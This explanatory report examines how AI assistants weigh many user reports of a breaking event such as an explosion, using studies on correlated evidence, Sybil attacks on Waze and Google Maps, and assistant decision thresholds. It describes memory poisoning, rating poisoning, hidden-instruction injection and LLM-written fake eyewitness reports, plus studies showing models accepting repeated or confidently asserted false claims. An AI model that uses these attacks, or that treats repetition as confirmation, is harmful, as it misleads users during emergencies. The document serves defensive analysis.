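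The models answered each problem twice, once with a prompt that only presented the reports and once with an added instruction to count the earliest report from each source once and ignore the rest. This is a common way to prevent double counting, but it is right only when the other reports add no new information.

For example, suppose the claim starts at 50% and all six reports support it. The correct probability then depends on the correlation, but the instruction always leads to the same answer.

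| Correlation within each source | Correct probability | Probability if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct probability in all but three of 5,952 cases. With the instruction, they followed the rule just as precisely and became less accurate wherever the correlation was below 1.

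At a correlation of 0, the models weighed the evidence correctly without the instruction. Their average squared error was 0.133, the lowest possible because the reports leave some doubt about the truth. The instruction made them discard two-thirds of the reports, which increased each model's error by 0.044, or about a third.

The same instruction helped some weaker models. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports from one source too much weight at every correlation. The instruction made it less accurate at correlations of 0 and 0.3 and more accurate at 0.6 and 1. GPT-6 Luna had the opposite fault and often just repeated the starting probability. The instruction made it more accurate at a correlation of 0, even though it rarely followed the rule. When the rule required an answer other than the starting probability, Luna gave that answer once in 415 attempts.

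A provider that checked only whether its model obeyed the instruction would therefore misjudge whether the instruction helped. At a correlation of 0, Opus and Sol obeyed perfectly and became less accurate, while Luna mostly disobeyed and improved. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing a model's accuracy with and without an instruction before adopting it.

In a gentler note, they explained that a copy adds nothing but that different reports from one source may add something, and they warned against both overcounting and undercounting. The note barely affected accuracy in most cases and never raised any of the four models' average squared error by more than about 0.0002. When an assistant has no information about how its reports are related, this note is safer than an order to count each source once, although it helped Haiku less when the reports were copies.

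These results are much more encouraging than those for Llama 3.2 and phi4, but the task was different. Shao and colleagues told the models which source each report came from and how strongly the errors were correlated. With the exact numbers, both Opus and Sol matched the full-information answer in all 998 cases. When a verbal description of the dependence later replaced those numbers, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Some of this drop was unavoidable because the correct answer depended on the missing numbers.

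The best models can evidently do the arithmetic once they know how the reports are related. With forty messages about an explosion, working out how they are related is the hard part, and Bara's theorem shows that the text may not contain enough information to do this.

### Repetition against an official source

Repetition can also outweigh a source that a model would otherwise prefer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or organization, each attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user. They measured how much the attribution changed the probability that the model assigned to each answer.

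The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

The researchers then showed the models one government table and two identical tables from different social media users that contradicted it. All 13 models switched to the users' version. The models could have been reasonably following the majority, so the researchers tried two variations. In the first, they listed both users above a single table, which kept the majority but removed the repetition. The models' preferences shifted by only about 6 percentage points on average, and they still favored the government's table. In the second, the researchers showed the same table twice and attributed it to the same user both times. Preferences shifted by about 30 points, and the models again switched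 to the user's version, although only one user had supported it.

The models were therefore responding mainly to seeing the text twice. If an assistant pastes search results into its prompt, one post retrieved twice could outweigh a police statement, and two witnesses' accounts summarized in one line might hardly count.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition. This reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. Additional training worked better. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and added a prompt about credibility. Together, these reduced the effect of repetition by 78% in conflicts between a government agency and a social media user.

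The models had to choose between two answers without writing out any reasoning. In another version, they could say that the question could not be answered, but most rarely did, even though they could not settle it from the conflicting tables. All 13 models are older than the Claude and GPT models that Shao and colleagues tested, so current assistants may behave differently.

Preferring official sources can also lead to the wrong answer, as it would have in 2010, when Chile's government did not at first acknowledge the tsunami. Repetition is a problem whichever side is correct, because it changes a model's answer without adding evidence.

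### What one user says

Before an assistant can weigh forty people's claims, it has to decide how much to trust each person. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models respond when someone proposes an answer to a problem. They ran over ten million trials with 12 models, mostly on arithmetic and logic. In a typical trial, a user or a software tool gave 137 as the answer to 4 × 28 + 15, and the model then had to calculate the answer, which is 127.

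All nine models in the main arithmetic test accepted wrong answers more often from a tool than from a user. When the answer came from a user, "My calculator showed" persuaded all nine more often than "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. Someone who writes "my seismometer app recorded a blast" might likewise be believed more often than someone who writes "I think I felt a blast", whether or not the app exists.

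Kawada and Kellis explain why a model cannot solve this by reading more carefully. If a false claim can contain exactly the same text as a genuine one, the text cannot prove where it came from. The proof has to come from outside the text, for example from a cryptographic signature that the user cannot forge. Such a signature could show that an eyewitness's message came from a particular device, but not that the device's owner felt anything.

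The models also gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs. On the arithmetic problems, they gave their earlier preference between the two answers only 20% to 65% of the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. If the same happens with a breaking event, an assistant might start with a sensible base rate and then largely abandon it because a user made a confident claim. The comparison is only suggestive, because arithmetic has no base rate in this sense.

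Repeated messages had less effect in this study than in the others. When a model received the same tool message twice, the second had little effect. When a tool and a user separately gave the same answer, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their individual effects, by 39% to 71% of the first message's effect. A model should discount copies, but it should count each independent witness in full. If it discounted every later witness this way, it would be slow to accept reports of a real explosion.

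In the logic problems, Kawada and Kellis first asked the models whether a proposed solution was valid. When the models later saw the same solution while solving the problem themselves, they adopted it in 93% to 100% of the cases where they had correctly rejected it. So even if an assistant can recognize a copied report when asked, it may not use that knowledge when it answers a question about the event.

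*TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) looks at trust more directly. It defines trust as a model's willingness to act on a claim that it cannot verify and that would cause problems if false, such as a user's claim to have completed a step or to hold a professional qualification. The researchers built 2,000 conversations, each with one reply that relied on the user's claim and one that helped without relying on it.

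From these examples, the researchers learned a pattern of numbers to add to a model's internal activations, the values it computes while processing text. Adding the pattern made all six tested models more trusting, and subtracting it made them less trusting. The researchers compared each altered answer with the same model's normal answer, so the results show that trust can change but not how trusting the models were to begin with.

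Lowering trust clearly helped when an attacker hid instructions in the data a model was reading. The strongest reduction cut the success rate of these attacks on Qwen3.5-27B from 33.6% to 7.1%. But strong reductions also made models worse at legitimate tasks. An assistant that trusted every user less would face the same tradeoff when users report breaking events.

The researchers could also lower trust in users without lowering trust in the data that tools returned, so a provider could set different levels of trust for different sources. This would not help separate forty honest witnesses from forty people repeating a post, because all of them are users.

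### What eyewitness messages would change

None of these six studies gave a model many people's firsthand accounts of one event. Bara used memos, Metales and colleagues used news articles and invented claims, and the others used tables, arithmetic or artificial reports. The results are good evidence that some models mistake repetition for support, but they can't show how often an assistant would make this mistake with real witnesses' reports.

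Witnesses' messages differ from articles in ways that could lead a model to count too few independent reports or too many. The messages are short, and people who felt the same thing often describe it in the same few words, so a model that has learned to distrust identical text might dismiss their reports. People who read about the event can also retell it in their own words and sound like separate witnesses. The messages lack the labels that Shao and colleagues provided, and some of the people who could supply the missing information may already have left the conversation.

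A closer test would use real messages sent after known events, together with retellings of a single post, and label each message as one or the other. It would also need sincere false alarms like the one at Oxford Circus. Researchers could then vary the number of witnesses and the number of retellings separately, and measure how often a model wrongly confirmed or wrongly denied that an event had happened.

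## What can coordinated false reports do to an assistant?

One person with forty accounts could send an assistant forty reports of an explosion. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many people to gain more influence. An assistant that treats each account as a separate witness would count forty witnesses when it has only the word of one person, who may be lying.

### Why one party can pass for many

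The term "Sybil attack" comes from the title of a 2002 paper by Douceur on networks in which strangers' computers store files and do work for each other. Such a network might keep a file on five computers so that no single dishonest owner can destroy it. If one person secretly runs all five, the extra copies give no protection.

Douceur argued that a computer has only three ways to learn whether two strangers are really different parties. It can ask a trusted authority, test the strangers itself, or rely on others it has already accepted. He then proved that without an authority, the other two methods fail under any conditions a large network could realistically meet.

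A test can show that two strangers are separate parties only if it requires something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time an ordinary computer needs for one. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to pass, so an attacker with 50 times that computer's power can pass as 50 participants. The network also has to test everyone at once, or the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and create as many identities as they like.

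Having existing members vouch for new ones does not help either. If a network accepts anyone whom three members vouch for, an attacker who gets three false members in can use them to vouch for any number of others.

Douceur also warned that many systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organizations that assign them, and one that uses keys built into devices relies on the manufacturer. Similarly, an assistant's provider that requires a phone number for each account relies on phone companies to make numbers hard to get in bulk.

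An assistant's provider is a central authority, so Douceur's proof doesn't rule out a defense. But the provider usually knows only which account sent a message, and one person can hold many accounts.

### Simulated drivers on Waze

Waze is a navigation app that estimates traffic from the movement of drivers' phones and lets drivers report accidents, hazards and police. It had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) showed that software could pose as Waze drivers. They tested this on nearly empty roads in the middle of the night and stopped if a real user came near.

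On a road with no other users, one slow simulated car was enough to make Waze show a traffic jam. When there were several cars, Waze gave extra weight to the majority. According to the formula Wang and colleagues inferred, if three cars drove at 10 mph and two at 30 mph, Waze would estimate about 13 mph, compared with a plain average of 18 mph. This weighting keeps one odd phone from distorting the map, but it gives a false majority more influence than an average would. In a 50-minute test, three simulated slow cars kept a false jam on the map even though two simulated fast cars regularly drove through it.

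False accident reports spread further because Google Maps displayed them, without checking them, about two minutes after Waze did. A driver who saw the same false report in both apps might have taken the second as confirmation of the first.

Waze also removed an event after two users in a row marked it "not there". Two false accounts could presumably have removed a real accident this way, so coordinated reports can make an assistant deny a real event as well as believe a false one.

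As a defense, Wang and colleagues proposed that phones occasionally detect each other's Wi-Fi signals as they pass on the road, and that Waze record these encounters. Simulated cars never encounter real phones, so they would form a group with few links to everyone else, which an algorithm could find. In a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 false ones, the method identified nearly all the false ones when the attacker had one physical phone. The attacker needed at least 500 phones, and had to take them out among real drivers, to make the method do no better than guessing.

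In April 2016, two months before the researchers presented this work, Waze updated its app to send a user's location only while the user was driving. This cut the location data from a typical user to about a tenth. Waze wrote in its documentation that the purpose was to save energy. The researchers had also reported to Google that strangers could track drivers, and the update made this harder. It did not solve the problem of false drivers, and it probably left Waze with less data for checking whether a car was real.

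### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a cart of 99 phones through Berlin while Google Maps showed a traffic jam on the street. Each phone had its own Google account and SIM card, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). He had spent more than a year gathering them, mostly by renting and by borrowing from friends. Other people later repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

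Android Authority reported, based on Weckert's account, that the false jam disappeared from Maps if one vehicle drove past the cart at normal speed. This response makes sense, because phones can move slowly for many reasons, but a car can hardly drive at normal speed through a real jam. An assistant rarely gets evidence this strong against a reported explosion, since someone who heard nothing may just have been indoors.

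Checks on devices or locations would not have exposed Weckert, because all 99 phones were real and were moving slowly along the street where they appeared to be. The mistake was to infer that each phone was in a car. Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where the phones of people walking in the street had caused Maps to show a huge jam, although nobody there was trying to deceive anyone.

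Google replied to Weckert's project with a joke about traffic "via car or cart or camel", and the defenses it has described since then are for reviews and edits to Maps. In *How Google Maps protects against fake content*, Wichiencharoen (2023) explains that Google temporarily switched off ratings for a bar in Missouri after a spike in one-star reviews. In *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*, Samantaray (2026) says that Google responds to spikes in spam by removing the fake reviews, pausing new ones and displaying a notice explaining why. Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion, so roughly one in five broke its rules.

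Pausing restaurant reviews does little harm, because diners can wait a few days to post. But an assistant that stopped counting reports whenever they spiked would also ignore real witnesses, since a real explosion causes a spike too. An attacker could also trigger the pause on purpose. Wang and colleagues similarly warned that if Waze ignored all inconsistent reports, attackers could disable it by sending inconsistent data.

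### How shared memory can spread a false claim

Shared memory has a weakness that public posts do not, because one user's claim can reach other users without anyone seeing who made it.

Sharing know-how between users does help agents. Hu and colleagues tested ShareMem, their pool of shared know-how, on tasks such as using websites. Agents with access to the pool got 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points more of the steps right than agents limited to their own user's history. Agents that could also access other users' preferences were generally less successful than those that shared only know-how.

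In one test, ShareMem stored lessons only from tasks that an agent had completed with full marks. This filter is useful for know-how, but an assistant can't apply it to a claim about an explosion, because nobody can score the claim in the first few minutes.

Shared memory can mislead people even when everyone is honest. Yang, Li and colleagues (*No Attacker Needed*, 2026) studied two agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One answered questions about hospital records, and the other worked in a simulated Slack workspace. In one example, a user asked how many patients there had been "last year" and explained that this meant the past 12 months. The agent stored that definition and applied it when another user asked about "last year", meaning the calendar year, so it answered 2 instead of 0.

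The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. They gave the agents related tasks from other users, choosing only tasks that the agents could do correctly without the stored convention. The convention changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The rate across all of an agent's work would be much lower, since most tasks are unrelated to any given convention.

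Yang and colleagues also had a language model remove personal conventions from each entry before the agent stored it. The rate fell from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace. It fell less on the two hospital databases, from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, where the conventions remained in stored program code. On one of these databases, nearly all the errors were confident wrong answers that a user would have no reason to question.

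A claim about an event could lose its context in the same way. Suppose a safety officer planning a drill tells a company's assistant to assume there has been an explosion in Building 4. If the shared memory records the explosion but not the drill, a colleague who asks about Building 4 may get a false alarm.

Storing a claim can also make it sound more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which agents sometimes recorded a claim in their notes more confidently than the user had stated it. "I think I heard an explosion" might become "There was an explosion". When the researchers edited such notes, the agents relied on them less.

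Deleting a false entry may not be enough to correct the memory. In another study that Lin and colleagues describe, removing harmful skills from an agent's memory recovered little of its lost performance, but more was recovered when everything derived from those skills was removed too. To retract a false report, an assistant therefore needs to know which later notes came from it. The survey recommends recording where each memory came from, limiting whose memories an answer can draw on, and being able to restore an earlier version of the memory.

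Attackers can also plant false entries deliberately. Yang and colleagues cite research in which an attacker did this to a shared memory using only ordinary queries. Attackers can use outside documents too. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used them to get GPT-5.5 to store false memories in up to 99.8% of tests, although these affected only one user's memory.

### What one user's ratings can change

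Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether many honest users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would outweigh one dishonest user's when a model is trained on both. They trained a small open model on a mixture of ordinary feedback and feedback from a simulated attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only write prompts and rate the answers.

The attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 ratings. After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one as much as 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The number of false ratings mattered more than their share of the total. When the attacker supplied 100 ratings and other users supplied 10,000, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

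The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as an assistant normally does. With most amounts of false feedback, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. Commercial models are also much larger than the one in these tests, and their providers may filter the ratings.

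Training on ratings takes at least hours, so false ratings mainly threaten the accuracy of what a model says about an event afterward. A provider can limit how many ratings it uses from each account, but an attacker with many accounts can get around that limit.

### Minimum group sizes in Clio

Clio, the system Anthropic uses to find patterns across many private conversations, discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. It does this to protect privacy, because a summary of a very small group could reveal what one person said. The rule also keeps someone with a single account from creating a visible pattern by sending the same message repeatedly.

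But requiring a minimum number of accounts does not ensure that as many people are behind them. If a provider set the minimum at 50, the results would omit 40 honest witnesses to an explosion but show one person with 60 accounts as a group. The rule works worst in small places, where even a real disaster may have only a few witnesses who use the assistant.

If a provider fed such results directly into answers, staff could no longer investigate suspicious groups first, and attackers would have a much stronger reason to create false ones.

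### When an assistant's answer comes back as testimony

An assistant can also multiply a false report on its own. Suppose three people mistake a backfiring truck for an explosion, and the assistant tells the next 500 people who ask about the noise that some users have reported an explosion. If 4% of them write again about the explosion, perhaps to ask whether it is safe to go outside, the assistant receives 20 more messages. It now has messages from 23 accounts, all in different words, but its only evidence is still what three people heard. If it starts telling users that "many people" have reported an explosion, more of them will write.

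Engineers have seen this problem in networks of computers that exchange estimates. Bara cites research from 2003 on how a computer's estimate can return to it as part of another computer's estimate. If the first computer counts the returning estimate as new evidence, it assigns too much confidence to its own estimate.

The loop also makes an attack easier. An attacker needs to send only enough false messages to get the assistant to mention an explosion, and honest users then send the rest of the messages.

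An assistant's false denial can reinforce itself in the same way. If the assistant says there was no explosion, some witnesses will decide they were mistaken and not report what they heard, while other users will repeat the denial. An assistant that treats the lack of reports as evidence will then become more confident in its error.

A provider has a record of what its assistant told each user, so it can leave out messages from anyone who had already received an answer mentioning the explosion. This would avoid counting users who repeat what the assistant told them, but it would still count people who heard the claim from a friend or saw a screenshot of the answer. Messages from before the assistant first mentioned the explosion are therefore the safest to count.

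This rule would exclude some real witnesses. Someone might ask about a noise, receive the assistant's answer and then write that their windows have broken. The assistant shouldn't count this person as a new witness to the noise, but it should keep the report of broken windows because that is new information.

### Varied accounts at almost no cost

Identical wording exposed the posts behind Grok's false headline about an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv as coordinated. An attacker can now have a language model write forty eyewitness reports, each with different spelling mistakes and a different view of the street. Different wording therefore no longer suggests different witnesses, and the small details that usually make a witness convincing are easy to invent. Bara cites 2026 research in which differently worded passages created false corroboration and got past filters meant to catch near-copies.

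Groups that run influence campaigns already use AI to write posts and comments. OpenAI has banned accounts for this and reported that many of the campaigns attracted little attention. An assistant that counts posts would still count these, even if too few people read them for the campaign to persuade the public.

An AI agent that can send messages could also send a false report on its user's behalf without anyone asking it to, for example because it misread a situation. One such report would do limited damage. But if many people's agents run on the same model, they may all misread the same situation and report it at the same time. The accounts would belong to different people, so checking identities would not reveal the problem. An assistant would need to know whether a person had observed the event or an agent had written the report on its own.

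### What each defense costs

The value of a defense depends on how many fake accounts an attacker needs to defeat it. At its moderate setting, the USGS tweet detector triggers at ten messages a minute if there were none in the past hour. An attacker could fool an assistant with a similar detector using only ten accounts that each send one message within a minute.

If each account costs the attacker $2, the false alarm costs $20. Raising the threshold to 100 messages a minute would increase the cost to only $200, and the detector would then miss a real explosion in any town where fewer than 100 people a minute would write to the assistant. Making each fake account more expensive therefore makes more sense.

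| Defense | What an attacker has to do | What it costs an honest witness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | Create accounts early and wait, or buy old ones | The assistant ignores anyone who joined recently, including people who joined because of the event |
| Verified devices | Get a real phone for each account | People without a suitable phone don't count, and everyone loses some anonymity |
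| Location checks | Fake a location, or take phones to the place if the check is strong | The witness has to reveal where they are |
| Rate limits | Use more accounts | Almost nothing, because one message is enough |
| Follow-up questions | Have a language model write consistent answers | Time, possibly during an emergency |

Rate limits are worth having because they inconvenience honest users so little, but they would not stop ten accounts that send one message each. A minimum account age stops people who act on impulse but hardly affects those who plan ahead. Wang and colleagues found that one program could register 1,000 Waze accounts in a day, and an attacker would then only have had to wait for them to reach the minimum age.

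Verifying a phone number is also weaker than it seems, because attackers can use disposable numbers. Requiring a real device is stronger, and Weckert's long search for 99 phones shows how much work this can create for attackers. But they would need only ten phones to trigger a detector set at ten messages a minute.

A phone's reported location is poor evidence because software can fake it. Wang and colleagues considered checking whether a user's internet connection came from a mobile network, but noted that an attacker could use a mobile data plan. Their record of meetings between phones would be much harder to fake, but a provider would have to store who had been near whom. A witness to police violence, for example, might stay silent rather than be part of such a record.

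One person could not hold forty conversations at once, so asking forty accounts follow-up questions at the same moment would once have helped show whether forty people were behind them. The test would have worked much like Douceur's puzzles, with human attention as the resource an attacker could not easily multiply. A language model can now answer for all forty accounts, so good answers are no longer strong evidence that there are forty people. Follow-up questions still help to separate firsthand reports from secondhand ones when people are honest.

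None of these defenses can stop forty real people who agree to tell the same lie. Each has a genuine account and phone, and they may all be in the right city. A provider could look for signs of planning, such as accounts that have acted together before, but neighbors who use the assistant during every local emergency would show the same pattern.

A defense can still be useful if it makes false alarms rare compared with real events. Suppose a city has a large explosion once every two years and someone stages a convincing false one every year. If the detector triggers each time, only one alarm in three is real. Extra messages don't improve these odds, because the attacker can send as many as a real explosion would produce. A defense that stops nine out of ten false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real to about 83%. But if it also rejects so many honest witnesses that the assistant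 misses half of the real explosions, the share falls to about 71%.

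## When is corroboration adequate?

How much corroboration is adequate depends on what the assistant is going to do. If the reports are false, searching for more information does almost no harm, while sending an alert to a whole city can start a stampede. Evidence that easily justifies the search may therefore fall far short of justifying the alert.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose that p is the probability of an explosion, given the base rate and the reports, and that the assistant has to decide whether to tell people there has been one. If it tells them and is wrong, the cost is C(false alarm). If it stays silent and there was an explosion, the cost is C(miss). On average, telling them costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm) and staying silent costs p × C(miss). Telling them is therefore better when

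p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If wrongly asserting an explosion is 20 times as bad as missing one, the probability threshold for asserting one is 20/21, or about 95%. If missing an explosion is 20 times as bad as a wasted search, the threshold for searching is 1/21, or about 5%.

In odds, the threshold is 20 to 1 for the assertion and 1 to 20 for the search, so the assertion needs evidence 400 times as strong. If the probability starts at 1 in 10,000, the reports have to multiply the odds by about 500 to justify the search and by about 200,000 to justify the assertion.

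Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but rough estimates are often enough. If a false assertion is only 10 times as bad as a miss, the threshold falls from 95% to 91%. The harm from a miss also depends on who else will warn people. If nobody else will, the assistant's silence could lead to deaths, but if the fire department will warn them within five minutes, that silence delays the warning by five minutes at most.

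### Five responses to forty reports

The table applies the rule to five responses, ordered from least to most commitment. The cost ratios are illustrative. The second-to-last column assumes that the forty people who reported an explosion are eyewitnesses scattered across the city, and the last column assumes that they are all repeating one post.

| Response | Example costs | Threshold | Forty scattered eyewitnesses | Forty copies of one post |
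|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Stop denying it | A miss is 200 times as bad | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Say that many people report it and that it is unconfirmed | A miss is 4 times as bad | 20% | Yes | No |
| State it as fact | A false alarm is 20 times as bad | 95% | A loud bang, yes; an explosion, no | No |
| Alert others or take action | A false alarm is 100 times as bad | 99% | No | No |

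A ratio of 1,000 is more realistic for a search than 20, because a search takes only a few seconds. A single message with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the probability of an explosion from 0.01% to about 1%, which is enough to justify a search.

This level of corroboration is also enough for the assistant to stop denying the explosion, even though "there was no explosion" would still be right 99% of the time. That denial reassures users only slightly more than "I can find no confirmation of an explosion," and it does far more harm when it is wrong.

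The assistant should say that many people are reporting an explosion only if the count is true and an explosion is likely enough that the readers who take this as confirmation won't usually be misled. Forty scattered eyewitnesses easily meet the second condition. Even if their errors overlap so much that they count as only three independent reports, the probability that something happened is 99%.

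Forty reports of a loud bang across a city do little to show what caused it. Suppose that half of the bangs people notice there are explosions and the other half are sonic booms, thunder or planned demolitions. People report all of these in much the same way, so the forty reports leave the probability of an explosion near 50%. The assistant can state as fact that people across the city felt a loud bang, but should still call the explosion unconfirmed.

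The same uncertainty rules out an alert. Telling everyone in the city that there has been a loud bang would not be useful, and telling them there has been an explosion has an even chance of being wrong. Official warning systems sometimes issue alerts on weaker evidence, because a few seconds' warning can save lives and nobody else will give it.

If the forty messages all come from one post, they contain at most one observation, and the probability of an explosion is about 1%. Saying that "many people" are reporting an explosion would be misleading. If a user asks, the assistant can say that a post about an explosion is circulating and that it has found no other source.

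In practice, the assistant may not know whether the messages are copies or separate accounts. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the probability that something happened is about 50%. It can then say that it is receiving reports of an explosion, that some may repeat a single post, and that nobody has confirmed it. It can also ask a few senders whether they felt the blast themselves. Their answers could move the probability close to 1% or above 99%, and so change the response.

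### Safety advice that doesn't need a verdict

"If you feel shaking, drop, cover and hold on" is good advice whether or not there has been an earthquake. The assistant can't tell whether the floor is shaking, so it makes sense to leave that judgment to the user, who can. The same goes for "if you smell gas, leave the building and call the emergency number from outside." An assistant can give such advice in its first reply, before it searches or forms an opinion about what happened.

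The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, treats a medical question similarly (OpenAI, 2025). A user gets dizzy when standing up quickly and asks what is wrong. The approved answer explains the typical cause, notes that there are many others, and describes symptoms that call for a doctor. The answer that breaks the rules simply gives a diagnosis.

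The advice has to start from what the user can perceive, because different causes call for opposite actions. People should usually stay inside during an earthquake but leave after a gas leak. After a chemical release outdoors, they should go inside and close the windows. If an assistant assumes a bang was a gas explosion and tells everyone to go outside, it could send some of them into smoke.

Even conditional advice can cause harm when too many people get it. In the panic at Oxford Circus, people were hurt in the rush, although nobody had fired a gun. "If you can see a weapon, get out of sight" is safer there than advice that begins "if you hear people shouting," because people in a running crowd will hear shouting but won't see a weapon.

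### What journalists, crisis mappers and dispatchers require

Journalism's two-source rule became famous through the *Washington Post*'s reporting on Watergate in the 1970s. The reporters wanted at least one other source to confirm an unnamed source's allegation before they printed it. The Associated Press still generally requires more than one source when the sources are anonymous. It makes rare exceptions when an authoritative source gives an account so detailed that its accuracy is not in doubt.

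For journalists, a second source is someone with their own knowledge of the matter. Two officials who attended the same meeting can count as two sources, but an official and a colleague they told afterward should count as one, though a reporter may not realize that the colleague heard it from the official.

In the Sago mine disaster, reporters seemed to have several good sources for a false story, but all of them depended on one misunderstood message. In January 2006, an explosion trapped 13 miners in West Virginia. Late the next night, people at the command center overheard a message from the rescuers and passed it on, and word spread that 12 of the miners were alive. Reporters heard this from jubilant families, and the governor appeared to confirm it, so many newspapers printed it. About three hours later, the mining company announced that only one man had survived.

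Two sources also provide less certainty when the story is unlikely to begin with. If a story's initial probability is 1%, two independent sources with a likelihood ratio of 100 each raise it to 99%. If it is 1 in 10,000, as with the explosion, they raise it to only about 50%. Wu proves that, when missing confirmations count against a claim, a rule such as "two sources are enough" amounts to a probability threshold that falls with every additional source consulted.

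Crisis mappers publish much earlier than newspapers do. Ushahidi, a platform that began in Kenya during the violence after the December 2007 election, lets people send reports by text message, e-mail or web form and puts them on a public map. Moderators can approve a report for the map and mark it as verified in separate steps, so a report can appear on the map labelled as unverified. This is much like telling users that people report an explosion but nobody has confirmed it.

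To verify a report, volunteers may call the sender, look for another person describing the same event, compare a photograph with the location, or ask a trusted observer nearby. A different person or channel may be a separate source, but volunteers still have to check whether both reports came from the same original source, as they do when a tweet quotes a text message or the reverse.

Emergency dispatchers usually act on a single call. If someone reports a fire, the dispatcher sends an engine, because a wasted trip does far less harm than leaving people in a burning house. Further calls are mostly useful for deciding how much help to send and where. Many fire services send more engines when several people call about the same fire.

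Dispatchers also have to decide whether a second call reports the same event or a different one, a problem journalists rarely face. Dispatch software suggests matches based on location, time and type of emergency, but the call-taker still needs to ask what the caller can see, because the caller might be on the other side of the building, where someone is trapped, or two streets away at another fire. Similarly, an assistant that merges similar messages too readily could miss a second explosion.

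Even emergency services require corroboration where false alarms are very common. In 2000, police in Salt Lake City stopped responding to ordinary burglar alarms unless someone at the scene had confirmed a problem, because almost all alarms were false. They counted a guard's or neighbor's account as corroboration, but not a second signal from the same alarm.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

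OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It doesn't specify how much better each is than the next, but assigning points to them gives thresholds for when to answer and when to hedge. If the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 0, −2 and −20 points, for example, a hedged answer is better than no answer when it is more than 40% likely to be right, and a confident answer is better than a hedged one above about 95%.

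OpenAI also tells its models to "communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. It lists the knowledge cutoff and rapidly changing circumstances as reasons for uncertainty. A model that isn't confident enough should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it cannot give a confident answer. By default, it should use ordinary words instead of percentages, so an assistant that estimates a 50% chance that a reported explosion happened might tell the user only that it is unconfirmed.

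One example in the document resembles the case of the forty reports. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer describes what reports suggest and adds that neither company has officially confirmed it. OpenAI rejects an answer that states the reason as fact and one that dismisses everything as speculation for lack of an official statement.

The rules on user claims are mostly meant to prevent flattery. An assistant should not change its position on a factual question just to agree with the user, but it can still learn from what users report. If a user writes "my windows just broke," the assistant can revise its view because it has a new observation, which it would not get from a user who only pressed it with "I think there was an explosion, admit it."

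OpenAI has since revised the document. The company's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 18, 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, announced a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover, and forty private reports of an explosion would be a good test of that judgment.

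Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He criticized many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves models with little guidance for hard cases. Models also don't always follow the spec. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range on text-only prompts.

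Anthropic relies more on general principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior the company wants from Claude, and asks it to be open about how confident it is. The system prompt specifically covers events after the cutoff, and tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims it cannot check. The constitution also warns that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", so Claude has to weigh the downsides of declining to answer. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should provide basic safety information or refer the user to emergency services, whatever the business that deployed it has instructed.

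Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to fixed rules. They favor rules where errors would be severe, or where not having a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Alerting a city based on user reports meets both conditions, so there is a good case for a fixed rule, such as never sending an alert without a source other than the assistant's users. Judgment seems better suited to deciding when to search or how to word an unconfirmed report.

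### Imagining many senders

Because Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, the constitution also recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and asking which response would be best for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because they could do so little with the answer.

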